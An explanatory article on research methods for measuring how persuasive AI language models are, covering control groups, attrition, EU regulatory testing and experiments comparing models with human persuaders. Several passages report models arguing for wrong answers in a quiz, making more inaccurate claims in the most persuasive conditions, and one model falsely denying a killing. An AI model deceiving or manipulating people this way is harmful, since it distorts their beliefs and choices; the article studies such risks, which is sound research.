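# Social science methods in the study of AI persuasion and manipulation

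## What it means to measure persuasion, and who has studied it

Researchers in AI persuasion study whether, and by how much, AI systems change what people think and do. Most of this work concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, and developers then train them to answer questions and hold conversations. In a typical experiment, a researcher instructs a model to argue for a position, has it chat with volunteers, and asks the volunteers for their views before and after. Psychologists, political scientists and propaganda scholars developed the parts of this procedure long before chatbots existed, while studying films, leaflets, canvassers and covert campaigns.

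### How persuasive is this model?

A developer about to release a model, or a government deciding whether to worry about it, tends to ask how persuasive the model is. Nobody can answer that without more detail, because any figure applies only to particular people, a particular claim or issue, a particular comparison (a chat about another subject, a leaflet, a human canvasser), a particular way of measuring the outcome, and a particular time of measurement.

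These choices can change which model appears most persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen language models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on a third. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most capable models, which regulators care about most, it was 0.00. With only fifteen models, the 0.25 estimate is imprecise, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50. But eight of the nine tests gave stable results when the researchers split each test's items in half and compared the halves, so noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

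A model's measured persuasiveness can depend on whom it is asked to persuade and how the test is scored. One test asks a model to persuade someone to eat less meat, and it has two versions of that person, one easy to persuade and one hard. The two versions ranked the models in somewhat opposite orders (a correlation of −0.30). Another test asks for a paragraph in support of a false claim and counts a paragraph that corrects the claim as failed persuasion. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol look like a weak persuader, because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

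In seven of the nine tests, a second language model plays the person being persuaded, and real people may well respond differently. So these results are evidence about the tests, and only indirectly about how people respond to persuasion.

### Persuasion, attitudes, beliefs, behaviour

Dementaviciute and colleagues follow the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to their decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Both groups treat manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, as one kind of persuasion.

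"Intentional" is an awkward word for a language model. In practice, the researcher supplies the intention by telling the model what to argue for. A chatbot might also shift a user's views without being told to, and the same measurement would detect that because it only tracks changes in people's views.

An attitude is an evaluation for or against something, such as favouring a higher minimum wage. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition, donating or voting. The three are loosely connected. People can accept a new fact about the minimum wage and still oppose raising it, or come to support raising it and still do nothing.

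Papers do not always distinguish beliefs from preferences. Akbulut and colleagues use "belief" for a rating from 0 to 100 that, in their health task, measures preference between two invented food supplements. They found that ratings changed differently across the experimental groups, but found no significant difference in whether people asked to consult a health adviser or gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. A claim that the model "persuaded people about health" would therefore be supported only by the ratings.

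### The treatment effect and its units

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a congestion charge from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then chat with a model that argues for the charge. The other half, the control group, chat with the same model about something unrelated. Average support rises from 55 to 63 in the first group and from 55 to 56 in the control group.

It is tempting to report a gain of 8. But the control group gained 1 without hearing any argument, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time. The treatment effect is the average outcome of people assigned to persuasion minus the average outcome of people assigned to the control group:

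63 − 56 = 7 scale points.

A scale point is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. The 7-point figure is an average, so everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 70 while the rest did not move.

The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group did. In the DeepMind study, which had 10,101 participants, the control group read cards on the same topic, and the researchers chose cards that favoured one side. The effect is therefore the difference between having a conversation and reading one-sided material. In the health task it was sometimes negative. People who chatted with a model that had a covert goal, but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, strengthened their existing view less often than people who read the cards. The same conversations might have looked effective against a control group that read nothing.

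Akbulut and colleagues also report that outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The comparisons are of how often people in each country changed their answers or took an action, without subtracting the rate in that country's control group. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how people in each place respond to surveys and offers in general, regardless of who or what is persuading them.

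Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the congestion-charge study is 28 points, the 7-point effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. If it were 14 points, the same effect would be 0.5. A larger number in these units can therefore mean that the message was more persuasive or that people in the sample held more similar opinions.

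Votes, signatures and donations are yes-or-no outcomes, so the natural measure is the share of people who take the action. If 20% of the control group and 30% of the treatment group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points. Some papers also use "percentage points" for points on a 0–100 attitude scale, which can mislead readers into thinking that a 7-point shift means seven people in a hundred changed sides. Someone who moved from 70 to 77 on that scale was already in favour and only became more so.

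The DeepMind team reports its results as odds ratios instead. The odds of signing are 30 to 70 in the persuaded group and 20 to 80 in the control group, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A rise from 1% to 1.7% gives nearly the same ratio but adds less than one signature per hundred people, so it is hard to judge the size of an effect from an odds ratio without the underlying percentages.

### Three research traditions

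The experimental study of persuasion in social psychology goes back to Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who tested during the Second World War whether the US Army's films changed soldiers' opinions. After the war, his group at Yale ran laboratory experiments that varied the speaker, the message or the audience, one at a time. Psychologists have since developed theories about what an attitude is, when people weigh an argument rather than go by the speaker's status, and which attitudes resist change. AI studies take the attitude scale, the comparison group and much of their vocabulary from this tradition. The weakness of laboratory experiments is that participants are attentive and usually hear no one argue the other side.

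Political scientists study persuasion through survey experiments, in which respondents read a message inside a questionnaire, and through field experiments. In a field experiment, a campaign's actual letters, phone calls or doorstep visits go to a random selection of voters, and the researchers later compare those voters with the rest using surveys or precinct results. These voters may be busy, hostile or already tired of the election, as people usually are when a campaign tries to persuade them.

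Research on influence operations, which are organized and usually covert efforts to shape what a public believes or does, starts with a campaign that is already running and seldom involves random assignment. Researchers trace who is behind the accounts, how many people saw the material, and whether anything changed as a result. This adds a measure of reach, which persuasion experiments lack because they estimate only the effect per person. An effect on 0.13% of those contacted would be 1,300 people if a campaign contacted a million, while a message that could move every reader by 20 points has no effect if nobody reads it.

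### What campaign research led people to expect

The 0.13% comes from Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the best-known statement of how little persuasion to expect from a political campaign. The two political scientists pooled 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns and added nine studies of their own. Their estimates, in percentage points of vote choice, were these:

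| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with their own studies added | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures (votes on a law) | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
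| Primaries (votes to choose a party's candidate) | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaigns persuade one voter for every 800 they contact in the last two months of a general election. The most optimistic reading was one in 175.

Their own studies matter because the older ones on personal contact were too imprecise to support many firm conclusions. Working America, a canvassing organization, recruited voters into online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that respondents would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo, and everyone in either group who opened the door received an invitation to follow-up surveys. In the persuasive conversation, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then discussed the candidates' records on that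 issue, which is roughly what one would ask a chatbot to do.

In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. For an evenly split yes-or-no vote, the standard deviation is 0.5, so one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations and the average effect was about −0.25 percentage points, give or take 2 points. "Zero" is a fair summary, but these experiments alone could not rule out a one-point effect, which can decide a close election.

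The canvassers weren't simply bad at their job either, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, measured a week after the visits. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels and competing messages. They argue that close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most vote by party label. Voters can't rely on party labels in primaries and ballot measures, and far from election day the opposing campaign has hardly started. The ballot-measure result supports this explanation well. Kalla and Broockman also call the effects in primaries clear and significant, but the interval in their table includes zero, so the support there is weaker than their text suggests.

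Kalla and Broockman note that nearly every recent review had rejected the thesis, dating from election studies of the 1940s, that campaigns have "minimal effects" on voters. They counter that most of the evidence in those reviews came from observational data, primaries, or outcomes measured long before the vote.

Kalla and Broockman's finding is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns choices between candidates under party labels, late in a campaign. The congestion-charge experiment measured opinion on an issue, with no opponent, minutes after the chat. Survey experiments of that sort often found effects before chatbots existed, and Kalla and Broockman give timing and the focus on issues as likely reasons. So a 7-point shift after a chat does not contradict their finding, and it should not be read as a forecast of votes. They also left open the possibility that campaigns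 might one day find more persuasive messages.

### Why regulators want a figure

The European Union has come close to requiring providers to answer the developer's question. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way for providers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers who decline it will have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act's rules become enforceable in 2026 for new general-purpose models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

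The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would come from about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page describes harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone deliberately and strategically distort what large populations or a few powerful decision-makers believe or do. The means it lists are persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual. Signatories carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the market. Some developers already test for manipulation before release, and the DeepMind study describes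 the method behind the results in Google's Gemini 3 model card.

Much of what the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires of such tests is ordinary social science. Its glossary says internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test and free of methodological flaws. A provider may show this with, for example, large enough samples, adequate statistical power and control of confounding variables. External validity means that the result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, which a provider may show, for example, by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, which for harmful manipulation means including people who know how to measure a change of mind. Because the Code refers to large populations, teams need to measure more than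 an effect in the laboratory. Someone must also estimate how many people the model would reach, and under what conditions.

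## Random assignment and control groups in AI persuasion experiments

In the congestion-charge example, the difference between the two groups' averages measures the effect of the chat only because people were randomly assigned to the groups. If they had chosen for themselves, those who picked the chat about the charge might already have cared more about transport or been half persuaded, and some of the 7 points would have come from those existing differences.

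Random assignment solves this problem even when researchers don't know which differences matter. If a computer assigns people to groups at random, keen cyclists and stubborn drivers are each equally likely to end up in either group. The groups will still differ slightly by chance, and the confidence interval around the effect accounts for this.

### Why a before-and-after change is not enough

A group's average can change without any persuasion, as the control group's did in the congestion-charge example. For example, news may break between the two surveys, or scores may regress to the mean. If researchers select people for their high scores, some of those scores will be high by luck, so the group's average will tend to fall at the next measurement.

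Research on conspiracy theories is exposed to regression to the mean because it usually includes only believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and kept those who rated their confidence in it at 50 or more out of 100. Someone who wavers between 45 and 55 is included only if they happen to give a high enough rating that day. When such people answer again, some will give a lower number even if nobody has argued with them. In the second experiment, 203 believers therefore talked to the model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. They had passed the same filter, so regression to the mean would lower their ratings too, and subtracting their average change from that of the treatment group would remove its effect.

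### Choosing a control group

If a health service wants to know how offering a chatbot compares with doing nothing, the control group should receive nothing. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial on parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, had one group that received nothing, one that read public health material and two that talked to chatbots. The drawback of using an untreated control group is that the measured effect includes everything that comes with a chat, such as spending several minutes thinking about vaccines.

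In an active control, people have a conversation of similar length on a neutral topic, so both groups spend time with a chatbot but only the treatment group hears arguments about the issue. The neutral topic could have effects of its own, so Costello, Pennycook and Rand spread their control group across three topics. Even then, only the treatment group spends the chat thinking about the issue, and some people may persuade themselves rather than be persuaded by the chatbot.

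Comparing a conversation with static text on the same issue tests whether the conversation has more effect than the facts alone. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in the days after two attacks: the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Half of the participants talked to a model that argued against their conspiracy theory. As controls, a quarter talked to a model about cats and dogs, and a quarter read 15 sourced facts about the attack.

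In the Kirk experiment, belief fell by 7.5 scale points more after the debunking chat than after the neutral one, and by 6.5 points more than after the list of facts. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points relative to the neutral chat, but by only 2.2 points relative to the list, with an interval from −0.7 to 5.1. So there is good evidence that the debunking chat raised trust, but not that it raised trust more than the list did.

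### The Levers experiments

This section's extended example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three survey experiments with British adults. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and there were 42,357 separate individuals.

Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political stances on a 0 to 100 scale and explained their view in writing. They then had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with one of 19 models and rated the stance again. Persuasive conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. In the first experiment, a fifth of participants were in the control group. Most of them had a neutral chat, and the rest read a neutral text. In the later experiments, one in twenty participants was in the control group, and all of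 them had a neutral chat about topics such as pets or phones.

The control group could be this small because most of the comparisons were between different kinds of persuasion. Separate random draws determined which model a person talked to, which instructions the model received, whether it had information about the person, and, in the second and third experiments, whether it had extra training in persuasion. The researchers could estimate the effect of personalization, for example, by comparing everyone whose model had personal information with everyone whose model did not, regardless of the other draws.

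The table gives the main differences. The paper reports persuasion in "percentage points", but these are points on a scale. Accuracy is the share of checkable claims that a fact-checking model rated above 50 out of 100.

| Change | Persuasion, scale points | Accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, in models with the same later training | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
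| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 over "be as persuasive as you can" | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025, against all other instructions |

Model size had a clear effect only among models the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way. Among models with their developers' own tuning, the estimated effect of ten times the computation was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Random assignment supports a causal claim about which model a person talked to, but not about size alone, because models of different sizes also differ in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text,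 because they believe the versions are the same size. However, OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to confirm that nothing else changed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's attitudes more than expected, which added almost nothing. In the second, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict attitude change, chose among them. This worked well on open models but added only 0.6 points to the developers' own models. In the 2025 preprint, the second method raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organization without access to the largest models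 could therefore still build a fairly persuasive one.

Personalization added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Depending on the experiment, the model received either the person's initial rating and reasons or those plus details such as age and party. Models without this information could still adapt to what people wrote during the chat, so the 0.4 points measures only the effect of knowing about the person in advance. Adapting at all could have a larger effect.

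Of the eight sets of instructions, the one to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties the stance to the person's values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views at length. These techniques come from research on human persuaders, and people may respond to them differently when a machine uses them.

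The researchers also tested static text. A 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as conclusive evidence that AI conversation persuades more than static text. These conversations did persuade more than these messages, but people in the conversations also read far more material, which may explain part of the difference. *Just the Facts* replaced the debunking conversation with a single message that replied to each person's stated reasons for believing the theory, and the effect did not weaken substantially.

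### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims the models made in the conversations, then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' scores. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as accurate.

Claims were less accurate in many of the most persuasive conditions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the combination of model, instructions and training. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points across all conversations, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate,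 compared with 16% overall.

But among models with the same conversational tuning, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. There is also little evidence that false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect did not rise (−0.7 points, interval −1.7 to 0.3). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models that make more claims may run out of reliable ones.

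The accuracy averages leave out conversations with no checkable claims. The instructions affect how many claims a model makes, so they also affect which conversations are included. As a result, the groups compared on accuracy are no longer quite the ones created by random assignment.

### When people quit the chat

A similar problem arises when participants leave before the final survey. Someone who dislikes what a chatbot is arguing may close the window, while someone talking about cats has less reason to. In differential attrition, the groups lose participants at different rates or lose different kinds of people. The remaining groups may then differ in ways that random assignment had ruled out.

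Suppose a researcher assigns 100 people to each group and everyone starts at 50. The neutral chat changes nobody. The persuasive chat moves 80 people up to 60 and annoys the other 20, who drop to 40 and quit without giving a final answer. The effect then depends on how the researcher handles the quitters:

| Who is in the analysis | Average after persuasion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 80 who finished | 60 | 10 |
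| All 100, with quitters left at their starting score of 50 | 58 | 8 |
| All 100, if the quitters had answered | 56 | 6 |

Adjusting for people's starting attitudes would not help here, since everyone started at 50. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone in the group they were assigned to. It keeps the comparison that random assignment created, but it requires an outcome for every person. Using the starting score for missing answers assumes that quitters' attitudes did not change, which in this example overstates the chatbot's persuasive effect. It is better to let people leave the chat and still answer the final questions. The Levers design made this easier, because participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee.

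Dropout in real studies can be uneven across groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit in the debunking group, 3 in the neutral chat group and none in the group that read facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues kept the quitters in the analysis at their starting scores. They also calculated Lee bounds, which involves removing the highest or lowest scorers from the group with fewer quitters until both groups have lost the same share. This gives best-case and worst-case estimates of the effect for people who would have finished in either group. For belief in the person's own theory, the effect remained when compared with the neutral chat, but when compared with the list of facts, the interval around the bounds included zero.

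In the HPV trial, 39 parents in one chatbot group and 33 in the other began the survey but gave no final answer, compared with 11 in the group that received nothing and 9 in the group that read public health material. Those who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start, so losing more of them from the chatbot groups would make the chatbots look more persuasive than they were.

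People don't always leave because they object to the argument. In the first Levers experiment, the smallest model had the highest attrition, at 10.6% compared with 3.1% in the control group, and it was also the least persuasive. Participants may have left because talking to it was frustrating. Attrition made little difference to the estimated effects of the stronger models. When the researchers replaced missing answers with participants' starting scores, the effect of the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 11.8 points to 11.5. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared AI with human persuaders, attrition was lower in the AI groups in two of the four experiments.

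The timing of dropout also matters, because anyone who quits before the groups receive different treatment cannot be reacting to the treatment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether warning people about a chatbot's persuasive aim protects them, therefore counts attrition from the last page that all groups shared. After that page, 6.3% of the control group left, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the two groups that saw a warning. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice chatbots, had a much higher overall loss of about 29%, but most of those people never had a conversation, which suggests technical trouble. The test for a difference in attrition between its groups gave a p-value of 0.064, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 but is weak evidence that the groups lost people equally.

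Researchers can make randomly assigned groups less comparable by removing conversations that went badly. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk's killing, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Costello, Rabb and colleagues kept these in the analysis. Only people assigned to discuss the killing could encounter that error, so dropping those conversations would have removed people from that group only.

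### Why transcripts are weak evidence of mechanism

In a conversation, unlike in a leaflet, the persuadee's replies affect what the model says next, so the content depends partly on the person being studied. A curious person asks questions and receives many facts, while a hostile person gives a couple of short replies and leaves after hearing very few. The curious person may have been ready to change their mind anyway, so more facts would go with more persuasion even if the facts had no effect. The bias can also run the other way if determined sceptics keep demanding evidence.

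The number of claims in a conversation is not randomly assigned, even in a randomized experiment, so Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages across the eight sets of instructions they had randomly assigned. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. With only eight sets to compare, the correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

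Randomly assigning the instruction to use facts gives much better evidence than a correlation across individual chats, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. The instruction may also change the length, tone and apparent expertise of the replies. The experiment shows that the instruction increased persuasion, but we can attribute the increase to the number of claims only if we assume that these other changes didn't matter.

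The results for Grok-3, a model from xAI, give some reason to doubt that the number of claims predicts persuasiveness. Leaving aside the instruction to use facts, Grok-3 made about ten more checkable claims per conversation than GPT-4o of August 2024. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have been about 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.4. Its claims were also less accurate, so perhaps they were worse arguments.

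A more direct test is to remove a possible cause of the persuasion. The first experiment of *Just the Facts* randomly varied the model's instructions while it tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. The effect was about as strong as before when the model was told to inform people without trying to persuade them, but it shrank substantially when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Analyses of the transcripts and of participants' own explanations also pointed to factual argument, but the randomized instructions are the stronger evidence.

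In another condition, the researchers asked the model to keep its replies as short as possible, which roughly halved their length without clearly weakening the effect. This suggests that a few relevant facts may work as well as a long list, at least for conspiracy theories. But the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

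## Comparing AI with human persuaders and campaign advertising

To test whether AI is "more persuasive than humans", researchers need to add a group in which a person does the persuading, then subtract the human persuaders' effect from the AI's. Random assignment makes the groups being persuaded comparable, but researchers still have to choose the persuaders. A bored survey participant, a champion debater and a trusted friend would each set a different standard. The comparison also depends on how much the persuaders earn, how long they have to prepare, and whether they talk or type.

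### A quiz that paid both sides

AI will look more persuasive than it is if the human persuaders it is compared with have no reason to try. To avoid this, a quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers successfully and paid quiz takers for correct answers.

Each quiz had ten questions, including trivia, trick questions and short-term forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would rise. For each question, the quiz taker chatted briefly with Claude or another participant. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful. A control group took the quiz alone.

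Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when both argued for the right answer and 10.3 when both argued for the wrong one. Quiz takers got 70.2% of the questions right on their own, 62.4% when a human argued for wrong answers, and 55.1% when Claude did.

This does not necessarily mean that Claude was especially good at deception. People already knew most of the answers, so a truthful persuader had fewer wrong answers to correct. When the researchers removed the easiest questions, Claude's lead in truthful persuasion was no longer statistically significant, while its lead in deceptive persuasion remained.

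The human persuaders were also a weak benchmark, despite their financial incentives. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with about 70 for Claude. The chats were short, and the persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professionals.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' effectiveness stayed constant. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through one of these attempts, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, but seeing through a human persuader made no clear difference. The researchers did not randomly assign who saw through an attempt, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, a single short chat may overstate how persuasive AI would be over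 longer use.

Human persuaders could have other advantages over several rounds. They may adapt more flexibly to their partner, build rapport, and draw on common ground, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which includes a comparison of human and AI advisors. The researchers preregistered two opposite predictions, that AI would persuade more and that humans would.

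The quiz result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the model's lead over humans was statistically significant only for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person.

### From random laypeople to champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test for AI, in four experiments that ran between October 2025 and May 2026 with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 persuadees and 295 human persuaders. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first three experiments used ten British policy stances, such as raising the state pension age, keeping the monarchy and returning the Parthenon Marbles. Persuadees rated their attitude on three items, each scored from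 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person.

The table shows how far AI was ahead of each group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
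| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who researched their issues in advance and held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who received the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

AI's lead over champion debaters was 3.6 points smaller than its lead over random laypeople, a reduction of a little under half. An experiment with only random laypeople would therefore have greatly overstated AI's advantage over skilled humans. The tournament winners did almost as well as the debaters, and the canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, did no better than the tournament winners. The canvassers took part in a separate experiment, so differences of a few tenths of a point between rows mean little.

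The canvassers were also persuasive, moving attitudes by 6.9 points relative to a neutral chat, which would be a respectable result for many of the chatbots in earlier studies. Adding the AI's 5.9-point lead gives an AI effect of 12.8 points, nearly twice the canvassers' effect.

Low motivation is unlikely to explain why the human persuaders lost. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners, and the expert persuaders could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also chose their issues.

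The human persuaders might have lost because they were new to the task. Competitive debaters practise persuading judges, and they usually find out whether they won. Before the first experiment, their practice conversations took about an hour and a half in total and gave them no feedback on how much they had changed anyone's views. The tournament winners had learned only whether they had advanced to the next round. The models, by contrast, were instructed to provide information, which had worked best in the earlier Levers experiments.

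In a second experiment, the debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. This makes lack of feedback a less likely explanation for the AI's advantage, although longer or better training than a few weeks with a coaching tool might achieve more.

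Matching partners live could also have caused differential attrition, because an AI was always available but a persuadee assigned to a human had to wait until one was free, and sometimes was never matched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the failed matches did not change who was in the analysis, and that neither they nor the longer waits changed AI's lead.

### Slowing the AI down

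A model can write a long, detailed reply in seconds, while a person needs time to think and type. To test how much this matters, the researchers made some of the models match the debaters' message length and speed, with a target of 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds before each reply.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore adjusted the target every day, so that the average would come out right by the end. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already complete, the next target is:

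(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If a model has averaged 61 words instead of 51 halfway through, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words. Averaging 41 words in the second half would bring its overall average to 51. This matches the total amount of text, though individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

With these limits, AI tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 scale points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so neither side is likely to have been ahead by much. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Persuadees rated them about 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much persuadees learned from them. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood the persuadee fell by only about half as much, and the slowed models seemed more human.

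Because the researchers imposed the limits themselves, the result is fairly good evidence that much of AI's advantage came from delivering more material in the same conversation. A word limit and a timer would probably have done less to reduce an advantage that came from warmth or insight into the person being persuaded.

But the test changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Shorter messages also leave less room to answer an objection or explain an example, even with the same number of facts. And the debaters who tied with the slowed AI had been coached; uncoached debaters might still have lost to it.

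Across the human and AI groups, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was about one point and not statistically significant. These results fit the same explanation, although, as in the Levers experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims.

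Making more claims did not always mean making less accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A model can use its speed to overwhelm someone with falsehoods or to explain a policy properly.

Whether the normal or the slowed AI is the fairer comparison depends on the question. A campaign choosing between staff and a model for typed chats should look at the normal version, since it would have no reason to slow the model down. The slowed version is more relevant to whether AI has found better arguments than people, and its results give little sign that AI has.

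### Typing and talking

Canvassers and debaters normally speak, but in the experiment they had to type. The debaters' pace was 51 words in 92 seconds, or about 33 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People talk several times faster than that, and a voice chatbot cannot speak much faster than a person if its listener is to follow. If AI's lead comes mostly from the amount of information it provides, that lead should shrink in spoken conversation, even if the human persuader is no more charming aloud than in writing.

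Some features of the chat platform slowed persuaders down further. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so a canvasser with a file of well-tested answers would have had to retype them. Persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. These rules were sensible for the study, but a real campaign would not impose them on its staff.

Some evidence suggests that humans would not do much better in person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites studies in which political videos persuaded only slightly more than text, and in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. However, those studies did not compare people with AI, and watching a stranger on video is different from talking to a neighbour at the door. The human persuaders in the paper's own experiment were all strangers to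 the people they talked to, so the results may not apply to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

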